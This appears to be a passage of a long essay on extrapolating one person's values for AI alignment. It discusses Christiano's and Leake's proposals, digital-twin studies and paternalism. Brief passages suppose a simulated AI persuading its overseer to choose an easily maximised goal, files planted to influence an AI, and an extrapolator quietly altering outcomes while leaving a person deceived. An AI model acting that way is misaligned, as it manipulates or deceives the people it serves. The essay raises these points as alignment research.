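The solution is about 1.3 for Anna and 6.7 for Karl, so Anna wants to move even though she doesn't much like the coast. If Karl's own taste scored the move at 3, Anna's total would be about −0.7 and she would want to stay. She wants to move only if his own score is above 4, so her preference depends on a fact about Karl.

Anna's brain contains only her belief about Karl's taste. Suppose he has always played down his love of the sea out of consideration for her, because he knows she doesn't share it. The scan will then show that she is sure he is lukewarm about it, and the extrapolator will advise her to stay. But she is considerate of him too, so she would want to know that he loves the sea.

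In the extreme case, Anna wants whatever Karl would want. The extrapolator then arguably knows her ultimate value and lacks only a fact, as Fred did about the diamond, but finding that fact may take another extrapolation. If Anna wants what Karl would want after learning more and thinking longer, nobody can extrapolate her without extrapolating him too, and any spread in his volition becomes spread in hers. If Karl also wants only what Anna would want, scans of both would not help, because any answer fits as long as it is the same for both. An extrapolator could find a definite answer only if at least one of them had a preference of their own about the coast.

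### Company during reflection

Yudkowsky's formula for coherent extrapolated volition includes the condition that people "had grown up farther together". He says an extrapolator should not model the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". One reason is accuracy, since people predictably deal with other people. He also wants the extrapolation to include the social influences that make people kinder.

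These reasons can conflict, because an accurate forecast of Ruth's company would include people who made her worse. Yudkowsky allows the extrapolated volition to leave some influences out, so the extrapolator need not look for the most appealing trash-talk television show. But deciding which company improves a person requires the same kind of judgement as deciding that a sound argument counts and heroin doesn't. Yudkowsky expects detailed predictions of social interaction to be intractable, though no more so than predicting one person's volition, and would handle both by calculating the spread.

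For small changes, it makes no difference whether a person is extrapolated alone or with others. Fred needs nobody's help to choose box B once he knows where the diamond is. Discussion can help a great deal when someone has to think a problem through. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9 per cent of those working alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. But the puzzle has a correct answer that people can recognise when someone explains it, and an extrapolator could correct such errors in Ruth's reasoning without involving anyone else. The experiment is much weaker evidence that discussion improves what people want.

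Other people also contribute the point of view of those a decision affects, which better logic can't replace. The campaigner who wanted to outlaw green shoes might change their mind on seeing a printout of their own bitterness, which a scan could provide. They might also change their mind after meeting a woman who wears green shoes because her late mother gave them to her. The extrapolator could invent such a woman, but it would have to base her on the campaigner's own ideas about people who wear green shoes, which are part of what needs correcting.

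Leaving out other people therefore biases reflection towards what the person already thinks. Running the model many times with the arguments in different orders would not reveal the bias, because every run would leave out the same people. The extrapolator might find very little spread between runs and take this as a sign that Ruth's volition was settled.

Solitude itself could also change Ruth. Years alone can seriously harm a person, and any resulting wants would reflect the isolation more than they reflected her. The extrapolator could alter its model so that she never became lonely, but a Ruth who spent fifty years without missing her sister would already have lost something the real Ruth cares about.

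### Infants and other limited minds

Infants are the hardest case for extrapolating a person alone. Yudkowsky points out that the idea that infants are destined to become human adults comes from their genes and their parents, and isn't in the mind of a six-month-old. If an extrapolator gave that mind more knowledge and faster thought but followed only the infant's own wishes, the infant might never come to want to grow up as a human being. The result could be an extremely capable mind that still had a baby's concerns. Yudkowsky has the same worry about some people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, whose individual volitions might be too simple to include a wish for what most of us would call rescue.

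Natural science would help the extrapolator predict how an infant's brain grows. But children learn to speak and to care about others from people who speak to them and care for them, so a forecast of normal development has to assume a family. Different families would raise different adults, and nothing in the infant's mind gives a reason to choose one family over another. Unless we accept the capable baby as the answer, an extrapolator who knows nothing about other people cannot extrapolate the infant's values.

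Yudkowsky admits that a distant civilisation might tell us to let infants go their own way. He also considers a rule that any mind must first grow to an acceptable starting point, much as a six-year-old might have to reach eighteen before deciding where to go next. That may well be the right policy, but adults would be the ones setting it. A person with Alzheimer's differs from an infant because they once had an adult's values, which a scan from before the illness would contain.

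### How far remembered people can stand in

Unlike an infant, Ruth has spent 45 years among other people. She learned her language, her profession and most of her moral ideas from them, and she can imagine what her sister would say about almost anything. The test case is therefore less strict than it sounds, because a complete scan of Ruth contains a great deal of evidence about everyone she has known. An extrapolator that interpreted her memories better than she does might learn things about her sister that Ruth had missed.

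A person's own memories are sometimes all the extrapolator needs. Leibo and colleagues observe that what is appropriate between friends depends on their history together, as when two friends take turns paying for dinner. If Ruth remembers who paid last time, the extrapolator can tell from her scan whose turn it is.

Some people argue that extrapolating one decent person would take due account of everybody else. If Ruth cares about others, her extrapolated self will want to know what they want, and will give it as much weight as Ruth would think right on reflection. Critics reply that having someone's goodwill is much weaker than having an equal say, and that a selfish person's extrapolation might give other people no weight. This is a strong objection to letting one person's volition govern everyone. But it doesn't apply when the aim is only to find out what Ruth values, because how much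 she cares about others is part of what the extrapolator is trying to discover.

But even a generous Ruth can give weight only to people she has some idea of, and her ideas of them may be wrong. Medical research gives a rough measure of how well people know the preferences of those close to them. In a review of 16 studies, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) found that people who might have to decide on a patient's behalf predicted the patient's treatment preferences correctly 68 per cent of the time. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time. An extrapolator might infer more from Ruth's memories of other people than she does, but it can't recover what they never showed her.

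More thought can also strengthen a mistaken belief about someone else. Suppose Ruth once misread a letter and has believed ever since that her sister resents her. In every conversation Ruth imagines, her sister is a little cold, which seems to confirm the belief, and if Ruth thought for another year, she would only find more signs of resentment in her memories. The extrapolator should allow for some error in those memories, but it has no particular reason to suspect this belief, which her real sister could correct in one phone call.

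Remembered people also stay as they were, or change only in ways that Ruth can imagine. They are good substitutes for the real people in short extrapolations about familiar matters, such as whether her sister would miss the Sunday calls, but over fifty simulated years they would become characters Ruth had largely made up.

### Starting from one person or from everyone

Yudkowsky has another reason not to build a powerful AI on individual volitions, and it would hold even if everyone could reflect perfectly well alone. If the AI starts with a procedure that combines everyone's volitions, people could later choose to replace it with one in which each person's volition governs their own life. He thinks the reverse is impossible, and calls the change "a one-way hatch".

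If the designers started with separate individuals, they would have to set rules for who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. No single person's volition would have authority over these rules, so the designers would have to get them exactly right the first time. A collective procedure could leave these questions for later, for example by starting with the humans alive today and letting them decide whether to include chimpanzees.

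The argument for starting with collective extrapolation is that it keeps options open, and it doesn't require majorities to be wise. Yudkowsky says he would start from individuals if it were possible to go from individual to collective but not back. However, starting from the collective keeps the individual option open only if the majority allows it. He concedes that if 80 per cent of extrapolated people turned out to be selfish, they might vote to shut out the other 20 per cent, who could then no longer choose anything.

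The argument also concerns a single system with power over everybody. An extrapolator that only advises Ruth about her Augusts doesn't set the rules by which people live together, and she can stop using it if it works badly. So the argument gives no reason to avoid extrapolating her individually, though she may still need company while she reflects.

### Christiano's proposal

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out a precise way to define a goal through the reflection of one isolated person. *Indirect normativity* is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines its goal, instead of writing down the goal itself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* reduces the proposal to a mathematical model of a single human brain and an environment in which to place it. With the details that Bostrom gives in his book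 *Superintelligence* (2014), it works as follows:

1. Researchers record a very large amount of data about how one person responds to what they see and hear, perhaps with the help of brain imaging.
2. They define H as the simplest mathematical model that would produce all these data. They don't have to find H, because the definition only has to pick it out.
3. They describe a virtual room with a terminal connected to an ideal computer, which can be as fast and have as much memory as anyone could need.
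4. They define U as the utility function that H would produce after reflecting in that room.
5. They build an AI that tries to maximise U.

Nobody could run this process, but the AI only has to reason about what H would probably write, much as we can be confident that Ruth wouldn't ask for a solar system full of paperclips. The proposal also doesn't require using a scan to separate Ruth's values from her errors, since she does that herself in the room. But it assumes that whatever she finally writes expresses her values.

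The definition contains no other people, so Ruth has only what she can compute. Bostrom suggests that the person could run astronomical numbers of copies of themselves to help. Copies could divide up the work and check one another's reasoning, but every copy of Ruth would begin with the belief that her sister resents her. Ruth might also use the computer to search for simulated worlds that would explain her memories, and look for her sister there. But many different worlds would fit the same memories, and in some of them her sister does resent her.

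To Christiano's knowledge, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. One difficulty is that H may match Ruth in every recorded situation but behave differently in a bare room with an unlimited computer, which is unlike anything in the data.

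The person must also be able to use the room well. They have to organise a long investigation, avoid running programs that could deceive or harm them, and know when to stop. That may be reasonable to expect of a carefully chosen researcher, but Fred the hunter-gatherer has never seen a keyboard. Someone would have to teach him, and then he would no longer be reflecting alone. Isolation therefore suits having one competent person specify an AI's goal much better than it suits finding out what any given person values.

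Ruth could also use the computer to simulate the outside AI and see how it would respond to a draft of U. This could be dangerous, because the simulated AI would have a reason to persuade her to choose a goal that was easy to maximise. The obvious precaution is to avoid simulating the AI, at least until she understands it well enough to examine it safely.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the proposal assumes consequentialism, the view that what matters is how good the outcomes are, and that this assumption seems to fit ethics to the technology. Ruth may think a promise to her sister binds her whatever the outcome. A utility function over whole histories could assign negative value to each broken promise, but maximizing it might require breaking one promise to prevent two others from being broken, which she may reject.

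Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be a person. If so, an AI that ran such a model of Ruth would be keeping a conscious person in a room for centuries, perhaps with a simulated sister. He warns that requiring every model to be unconscious could distort the results, especially on moral questions about which simulations are conscious.

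### Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake's proposal, the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), lets one person reflect without anyone first having to model their brain. *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists work on QACI as an implementation of the long reflection, an extended period in which people would work out their values, or of coherent extrapolated volition. Leake and Persson develop the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, written at Orthogonal, an alignment research group. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* introduces the plan in narrative form.

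Suppose Ruth, the user, receives a large file (the question) one morning and saves another file (the answer) that evening. Both files are long and distinctive enough to identify this particular day in the history of the world. The proposal defines what Ruth would have written that evening if the morning's file had been different.

*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes the central operation. One function splits a possible world into the question file and everything else. Another replaces that file with a different one and leaves everything else unchanged. The changed world then runs until the evening, and a matching function extracts the answer. For any question q, QACI(q) is the answer Ruth would have given.

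Ruth has to live through the day only once, because all the other days are hypothetical. The hypothetical days can also form a chain, in which her answer each evening becomes the question for the next morning. The first hypothetical file could contain an explanation of the whole scheme and a request to start working out what she values. The chain would continue until she writes that she has finished and states a goal for the AI. A thousand days would give her nearly three years of daily work.

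QACI assumes much more contact with other people than Christiano's proposal does. Ruth spends each hypothetical day in the ordinary world, so she can telephone her sister and learn that there was never any resentment. The extrapolator with only a scan of Ruth could not calculate QACI(q), because that requires a world with her sister in it. However, everyone starts the same day afresh each time, so her sister never remembers the previous conversation and Ruth knows of it only from what she wrote down. Other people can therefore correct her facts and criticise her arguments, but they can't grow up with her in Yudkowsky's sense.

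Ruth doesn't grow up either, because however long the chain is, its last link is the same 45-year-old woman reading a long file. The present Ruth has to accept every conclusion, which protects her from gradual changes that could turn her into someone else. But this requirement also rules out any conclusion she could appreciate only after years of new experience, such as what parenthood would mean to her.

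A basic difficulty is finding the day. The mathematics has to cover many possible worlds, and *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* acknowledges that the splitting function would return "garbage" in the immense majority of them. The hope is that the correct matches would agree often enough to outweigh this noise, but nobody has shown that they would. Some of the apparent matches might also come from worlds in which someone had planted copies of the files to influence the AI.

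Errors can also build up along the chain. If each day's work had a 99.9 per cent chance of passing on everything important correctly, and nobody repaired mistakes, the chance of a thousand days without an error would be about 37 per cent (0.999^1000). Ruth could improve these odds by checking earlier work, but only with the abilities and mood she had on that one day. If she had quarrelled with her sister the night before, she would be angry with her sister on all thousand mornings.

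## What data about other people adds to a model of one person

Nobody can yet scan Ruth's brain completely, so an extrapolator would have to work from records such as her letters, bank statements and survey answers. These records leave gaps, and each one reflects Ruth's mood and circumstances that day as well as her values. Data about other people can improve the extrapolator's estimate of what she values now and show how people change when they learn more. With enough of Ruth's own records, the extrapolator hardly needs other people's data to estimate her present values, but it still needs that data to predict how she would change.

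### Pooling one person's records with other people's

Suppose the extrapolator wants to know how much Ruth cares about family relative to work, on a scale from 0 (only work matters to her) to 100 (only family does). Across the population, the average is 50 and the variance is 100, so about two in three people fall within 10 points of the average. The extrapolator has four records of Ruth, which average 70. Each record is a noisy measure with a variance of 400, because a bad shift or a family birthday can easily move it by 20 points.

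An extrapolator that knew nothing about anyone else would estimate 70. One that knew the population figures would suspect that luck explained part of the gap between 70 and 50, and would combine the two averages:

estimate = w × (Ruth's average) + (1 − w) × (population average), with w = 100 / (100 + 400/n),

where n is the number of records. With four records, w is 0.5 and the estimate is 60. If a hundred records also averaged 70, w would be about 0.96 and the estimate about 69.2.

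| Records averaging 70 | Weight on Ruth's own records | Pooled estimate | Expected squared error without pooling | Expected squared error with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 54 | 400 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 66.7 | 20 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 69.2 | 4 | 3.8 |

Pooling removes 80 per cent of the expected squared error when there is one record, but only about 4 per cent when there are a hundred. Plentiful records can therefore replace data about other people, and they make the choice of comparison group less important. If the extrapolator compared Ruth with nurses, whose average might be 60, its estimate from four records would rise from 60 to 65. With a hundred records, the estimate would rise only from 69.2 to 69.6.

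These errors are averages over the whole population, and pooling doesn't help everyone. With four records, pooling moves each person's estimate halfway towards 50. If people's values follow a bell curve, this increases the expected error for about one person in twelve, those more than 17 points from the average. If Ruth's true figure is 70, she is one of them, and her expected squared error is 125 with pooling and 100 without. The extrapolator can't avoid this by exempting unusual people, because four records aren't enough to identify them reliably.

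The hundred records also have to be about family and work. If they cover only the films Ruth has watched, the extrapolator has to learn how taste in films relates to caring about family, and it can learn that only from people for whom it has both kinds of data.

Even a hundred relevant records describe Ruth only as she was when she made them. They put her at about 69, but they don't show whether she would move to 80 or 40 after learning how nurses who had made each choice felt about it ten years later. Her past changes of mind are some evidence. If she has twice reconsidered her career after talking to older colleagues, she may do so again. But most people have few such episodes on record, and even fewer resemble the change the extrapolator wants to predict.

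### Learning from people who know more

Political scientists use the preferences of better-informed people to estimate what similar, less informed people would want if they knew more. They call these estimates *enlightened preferences*. Scott Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes a demanding definition from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, in which people have perfect information, including what they would know in retrospect "if they had a chance to live out the consequences of each choice". Her definition is close to Sidgwick's perfect forecast.

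The usual method needs only one survey:

1. Measure each person's opinion, their political knowledge and their background, such as age, income, occupation and religion.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts opinion from knowledge and background, and allows knowledge to have a different effect on people from different backgrounds.
3. Set everyone's knowledge to the maximum, leave their backgrounds unchanged, and use the model to predict their opinions again.

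For example, suppose the survey asks how strongly people support a new tax to pay for hospitals, from 0 to 100, and measures knowledge, k, from 0 to 1. The model might predict support of 40 + 20k for nurses and 60 − 30k for accountants. As k rises from 0.3 to 1, predicted support rises from 46 to 60 for nurses and falls from 51 to 30 for accountants. If Ruth is a nurse with a knowledge score of 0.3 and her own answer is 52, the extrapolator can start from that answer, add the 14-point rise for nurses estimated from other people's records, and predict 66.

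In 1996, Bartels used this approach to compare how Americans voted in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 with how they would have voted if "fully informed", as he describes in *How smart is the American voter?*. On average, a person's probability of voting for a given candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have among fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

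Althaus applied a similar method to policy questions from election surveys in 1988 and 1992. He found that greater knowledge would make the public more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others. When researchers extend the method to turnout, the results suggest that knowledge would mainly lead more people to vote and strengthen the preferences people already have.

The method assumes that Ruth would think like well-informed nurses if she knew as much as they do, which may be false. People who follow politics closely may differ from others in personality, tastes and values. If well-informed nurses support the hospital tax because politics attracts people with strong views about equality, teaching Ruth the same facts won't give her those views.

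The method may find effects where none exist. The number of adults in a person's household should have little to do with how they vote, but substituting it for political knowledge significantly improved the model's fit in three of the five presidential elections from 1992 to 2008. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that information is responsible.

Comparing Ruth only with nurses who share her values as well as her background helps correct the estimate if values come first and determine who learns about politics. But learning can also change values, as it might for Bob, whose moral views rested partly on confusion about consciousness. Holding values fixed would then remove part of the effect the extrapolator is trying to measure. A single survey can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show whether the values or the knowledge came first.

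Surveying the same people before and after they learn something gives better evidence. In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, bring them together to discuss the issue and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Because each person's later answers are compared with their own earlier ones, researchers can't mistake a lasting difference in personality for an effect of learning. If the statistical method predicted similar changes from the first survey alone, that would support using it where a poll like this isn't possible. But the participants also spend a weekend talking to one another, so the poll doesn't isolate the effect of information. This may be an advantage for an extrapolation that includes discussion.

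Even a perfect experiment of this kind estimates an average effect. If support for the tax rises by 5 points, everybody may have moved by 5, or a quarter of the participants may have moved by 20 and the rest not at all. To tell which group Ruth belongs to, the extrapolator would have to know what distinguishes the two groups, or how she has responded to similar lessons before.

The pooling formula also applies to changes in opinion. Suppose people move by 10 points on average after learning something, with a variance of 100, and Ruth once moved by 30 after a similar lesson. If that observation has a variance of 400, the pooled prediction is that she will move by 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points. The extrapolator could collect a hundred records of Ruth's present opinion in a few months, but it might have only one or two comparable changes from her whole life, so its prediction of how she would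 change would depend mostly on data about other people.

### Language models that answer as one person

A *language-model twin* is a language model given one person's records and instructed to answer as that person would. It uses data about other people even when the prompt describes only Ruth, because the model was trained on text by millions of people. To find out what Ruth's records add, researchers have to compare the twin with the same model without her records.

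*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), an early large test by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, modelled 1,052 Americans using transcripts of two-hour interviews with them. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the models predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The share of answers predicted correctly was therefore lower than 85 per cent. For example, if people repeat 80 per cent of their answers and the model predicts 68 per cent correctly, the score is 68/80, or 85 per cent.

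*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives later scores from the same project of 83 per cent with the interview and 74 per cent with only demographic facts. The interview added nine points, so most of the score was available without it. On economic games, in which people make choices about money, the normalised score was only 66 per cent.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, note that the interview data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. For a harder test, they invited back people who had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They ran 19 new preregistered studies, with 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes, and gave each person's digital twin the same tasks. The topics included politics, privacy, creativity and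 hiring by algorithm.

Accuracy in these studies measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the answers are one point apart out of a possible six, so accuracy is 0.833. Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
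|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A model that knew nothing about the person achieved almost nine tenths of the full twins' improvement over random answers. The difference in accuracy between the full twins and those built from demographic facts could easily be due to chance. The full records did improve the correlation, but correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. For example, suppose two people answer 2 and 4, and their twins' answers change from 3 and 3 to 3 and 5. The new answers are in the right order, but each is still one point off.

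Other methods brought little improvement. Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation was 0.232. Training on more data about other people does not guarantee a better model of one person. The study also tested Centaur, which was trained on about ten million choices by more than 60,000 people in psychology experiments. Its twins did worse than those built on GPT, although this may reflect the older model underneath Centaur or the format of the questions.

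Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins stayed too close to the model's default answers. The equivalent in the pooling example would be giving too little weight to Ruth's own records and too much to the population average. They note that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to the default answers than to those of the people they represented, with average distances of 0.175 and 0.252 of the scale.

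I don't think either result shows that the twins gave the default too much weight, because accurate pooled estimates have the same features. With four records per person, the true figures for family and work have a standard deviation of 10, but the best estimates have a standard deviation of only about 7. Predictions should vary less than the people themselves when the predictor is uncertain about them. The comparison with demographic facts is stronger evidence, because hundreds of additional answers barely improved accuracy.

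Kinzinger and Hartmann found a larger gain from personal data in a long-running survey of German households. They gave three openly available models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people and had them predict each person's answers to 183 other questions. With one model and method, accuracy was about 0.65 without any personal information, 0.706 with demographic facts and 0.762 with all the answers. The correlation rose from 0.265 with demographic facts to 0.504 with all the answers. Across all models and methods, the best accuracy was 0.788 and the best correlation was 0.590. Adding survey questions in random order worked about as well as starting with those that best distinguished people, so the gain came mainly from having more answers.

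The test questions probably explain much of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose their questions at random from the same survey that supplied the personal data. About two thirds were about work, income, housing or migration, and only seven of the 183 were about attitudes, values or personality. It is easier to infer someone's income from their job than what they want from life. The German results show that a long record can help a model infer facts about someone's life, but they are much weaker evidence that it can infer the person's values.

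People's writing might contain more of their character than a survey does. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging about 870 words each. The models then completed a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would, and the researchers compared the results with that person's real trait scores. They also ran the models without posts and drew scores at random from the distribution in a much larger population.

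The posts did not consistently improve predictions. When GPT-4 predicted how open people were to new experience, its average error was 0.50 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the population. But two smaller models had an error of only 0.47 without any posts. GPT-4's error also varied widely between people, from about 0.2 for the most open quarter to 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. A model would get such results if it rated everyone as fairly open, even with little information about each person.

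In general, the models did better with people near the middle of each trait than with those at the ends, whom they often placed too close to the average. Pooling causes this kind of error for the one person in twelve, whose values are also the hardest to guess without asking. The test used GPT-4 and three much smaller models, so newer models might infer more from the same posts. Reading the posts did bring some gains, such as reducing one small model's average error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68, though mainly because its default answers had been so poor.

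### Using other people to interpret a record

A twin may have the relevant answer in Ruth's record without using it well. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used other people's choices to find which answers mattered for predicting purchases. The people in the data had said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price, and had answered the same questions again in a later wave of the survey.

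An automated procedure proposed six themes that might explain the decisions and tested them on 20 people and 20 products. It kept two, restraint in spending and a liking for unusual brands, which together used only seven survey questions. It also determined when each theme should affect the prediction. For example, a liking for unusual brands matters only if the product is clearly mainstream or distinctive.

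Deng and colleagues then applied these rules unchanged to 30 other people and 20 other products. A small language model that read a person's whole survey history correctly predicted 57.3 per cent of the purchase decisions in one wave and 55.8 per cent in the other. With only the relevant answers and the rules, it predicted 62.3 and 62.6 per cent. The improvement required no new facts about the 30 people, because data about 20 strangers had shown which existing facts to use. But guessing would be right half the time, and people's own answers agreed between the two waves 85 per cent of the time, so the model was still far from reliably predicting what each person would buy.

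*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) divides each person's record into background, ways of making decisions, and values (roughly K, D and V in the earlier notation). For 100 people, two small models were 1.27 and 1.19 percentage points more accurate with the organised profile than with the full record. Adding the profile of values to the other two raised accuracy by 1.44 and 1.22 points. Adding the profile of decision-making to the other two brought no clear gain.

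This is weak support for separating values from beliefs and ways of deciding. Most of the gains were in predicting purchases, and only one of the two improvements over the full record remained statistically significant when the 17 kinds of task counted equally. The profile of values also included people's budgets, which can predict what they buy without being something they value. As with the smoker, better predictions don't show that the model has correctly separated values from everything else.

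### When a population is easier to predict

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might predict how many people would agree with something while remaining unsure about any one of them. Suppose each of 10,000 people has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing with something after reflection, independently of the others. There is then about a 99 per cent chance that between 79 and 81 per cent of them would agree. But the AI would be no more than 80 per cent sure that Ruth, one of the 10,000, would agree, however many other people it modelled.

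The calculation works because the models' independent errors tend to cancel out, but it can't remove errors they share. If an AI wrongly assumes that everyone becomes more generous on reflection, modelling another million people will only make it more confident in the mistake. Peng and colleagues found shared errors in their twins, whose average answer differed from the average human answer by 0.352 standard deviations, even though each study had about 700 participants. They calculate that you would expect roughly the same error from asking just ten people.

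One person's records sometimes allow the same kind of averaging. An extrapolator might predict fairly well how often Ruth will choose her family over work in the next hundred conflicts, while being unsure what she will do this Sunday. But whether to run her department is a single decision, so prediction errors can't cancel out.

### Patients who cannot answer

When an unconscious patient has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative to predict what the patient would choose. A review by Shalowitz and colleagues found that these predictions are right only about two thirds of the time, so researchers have looked for ways to improve on them with data about other patients.

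In 2007, the same researchers tested a single rule for everybody, which was to give life-saving treatment if the patient had at least a 1 per cent chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule matched people's stated wishes about as often as their relatives did. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would also use characteristics such as age, sex and religion to estimate what similar people want.

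One objection is that such a system would treat a patient as a member of a group and ignore their own reasons. In pooling terms, it gives no weight to records of the individual's views, which can be a serious error for someone with unusual convictions. Most people who are bleeding heavily would accept a blood transfusion, but a Jehovah's Witness may have signed a card refusing one. The card is only one record, but it is much less noisy than a remark made in a bad mood, and it should outweigh any amount of data about other patients.

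Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024. It would adapt a language model to the patient using their writing and other personal records, so that its prediction reflected their values and perhaps their reasons. Di Cursi and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the smaller models often failed to infer even broad personality traits from people's posts, which is a reason for caution. Messages about a relative's last illness would be far more relevant than ordinary posts, but many patients will have left none. For those patients, the system would have to rely on other people's preferences. Doctors should be able to see when it has done so, because they might otherwise mistake a fluent statement in the patient's style for evidence about the patient.

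Researchers usually check these predictions against what people say they would want in an imagined illness. But a healthy woman may say that she would never want to live on a ventilator, and then come to value her life on one. A predictor that reproduced her earlier answer would count as correct, even if that answer rested on a mistake about what life on a ventilator is like. Researchers could look for such mistakes by comparing what people on ventilators say they want now with what they said before they needed one.

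### Present answers and informed answers

The language-model tests have the same limitation, because they compare a twin's answers with its human counterpart's actual answers. Deng and colleagues used answers from two waves of a survey, but the later answers show only how consistent people are. None of these evaluations measures how well a twin predicts what someone wants after learning something relevant to the question.

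To score high on present answers, a twin may even have to reproduce a person's mistakes, such as Ruth's belief that her sister resents her. The extrapolator would still have to correct the belief and predict what Ruth would then want. Without evidence from people who have corrected similar beliefs, it would have little way to check that prediction.

Peng and colleagues found that their twins often failed in the opposite direction, by being too well informed. On questions with correct answers, they tended to answer perfectly even when the people they represented did not. Compared with the participants, they also trusted other people more, were more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare for everyone, and objected less to hiring by algorithm. One could take these twins for wiser versions of the participants.

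But the twins' knowledge came from the model, not from anything the participants had learned or thought through. The changes also tended to go in the same direction across very different people. This is closer to idealization than to extrapolation, since no path led from each person to their twin's answers. Accepting more decisions by algorithms is also not obviously an improvement. An extrapolator that used such a twin might report the model's default opinions as the result of Ruth's reflection.

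Researchers could test this directly by asking people for their views, having the twin predict what they will think after learning about the subject, and then teaching them and asking again. The twin would have to do better than two simpler methods of prediction. One assumes that nobody changes their mind, which would be right 80 per cent of the time if only a fifth of people did. The other predicts that everyone will change by the average that researchers have seen in similar people. If the twin beat both, that would be evidence that it captures something about how individuals respond to learning. Such a test could cover a weekend of reading and discussion, or perhaps a year in a new job, but researchers could not wait fifty years to check a prediction about who Ruth would become.

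## Whose word counts when the person rejects the extrapolation

Suppose an extrapolator tells Ruth that if she knew more and thought longer, she would turn down the job of running her department. Ruth replies that this is wrong and that she wants the job. Her reply is evidence about whether the extrapolation is correct. It may also settle what should happen, even if the extrapolation is correct.

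How strongly Ruth's refusal counts against the extrapolation depends on distance, Yudkowsky's measure of how hard the result would be to explain to her. Suppose the extrapolator began 80 per cent sure of its result. At short distance, people readily agree once they hear the explanation, so perhaps 5 per cent would reject a correct result and 90 per cent an incorrect one. Ruth's refusal then cuts the probability that the extrapolation is right from 80 to about 18 per cent. If she would need years of education to appreciate the result, half of people in her position might reject it even when it was correct. With the 90 per cent figure unchanged, her refusal would cut the probability only to about 69 per cent. The extrapolator can therefore dismiss her objection more easily when the result is harder for her to check.

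But even someone who accepts the 69 per cent can think that the decision is Ruth's.

### The present person and the extrapolated self

On one view, the present person decides. Ruth will have to do the job or live without it, whereas the wiser Ruth exists only in a model. This view can still allow interference with people who haven't rejected anything. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill describes someone about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. An officer may stop him by force, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thinks the officer should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too distracted to think.

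The view is harder to accept when the present decision is disastrous. Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back, and it grants the wish. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him.

The opposite view lets the extrapolated self decide, because it shares the person's basic concerns and makes fewer mistakes. But the present Ruth would then have to live a life that suits someone else. A machine might undo her decades of work for a cause because a wiser Ruth would have lost interest in it. Railton's version of the advisor reduces this problem, because it considers what the actual person should want in her actual situation. Knowing how much Ruth hates being managed, the advisor might tell the extrapolator to accept her refusal. The two views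 would then agree, but other extrapolated selves might not be so tolerant.

A compromise is to let the answer vary with distance and with what the extrapolator proposes to do. When Fred asks for the wrong box, Yudkowsky lists several possible responses, including advising him to ask for box B, letting him look inside both boxes, handing him box B, destroying box A with a flamethrower, quietly moving the diamond into box A, and letting him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Advising him or letting him look leaves the decision with Fred, while destroying box A takes it away. Moving the diamond gives him what he asked for and what he wanted, but leaves him believing that he guessed correctly. So even when Fred's volition is perfectly clear, it doesn't determine what anyone may do about it.

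### Berlin's warning

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against coercing people in the name of their real selves. He distinguished negative liberty, the absence of interference by others, from positive liberty, being one's own master. People who want to master themselves may come to see themselves as split between a higher, rational self and a lower self that needs discipline. Rulers can then claim to speak for the higher self, perhaps by identifying it with a nation or a class, and coerce actual people on its behalf. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what people actually choose with what they would choose if they were something they are not.

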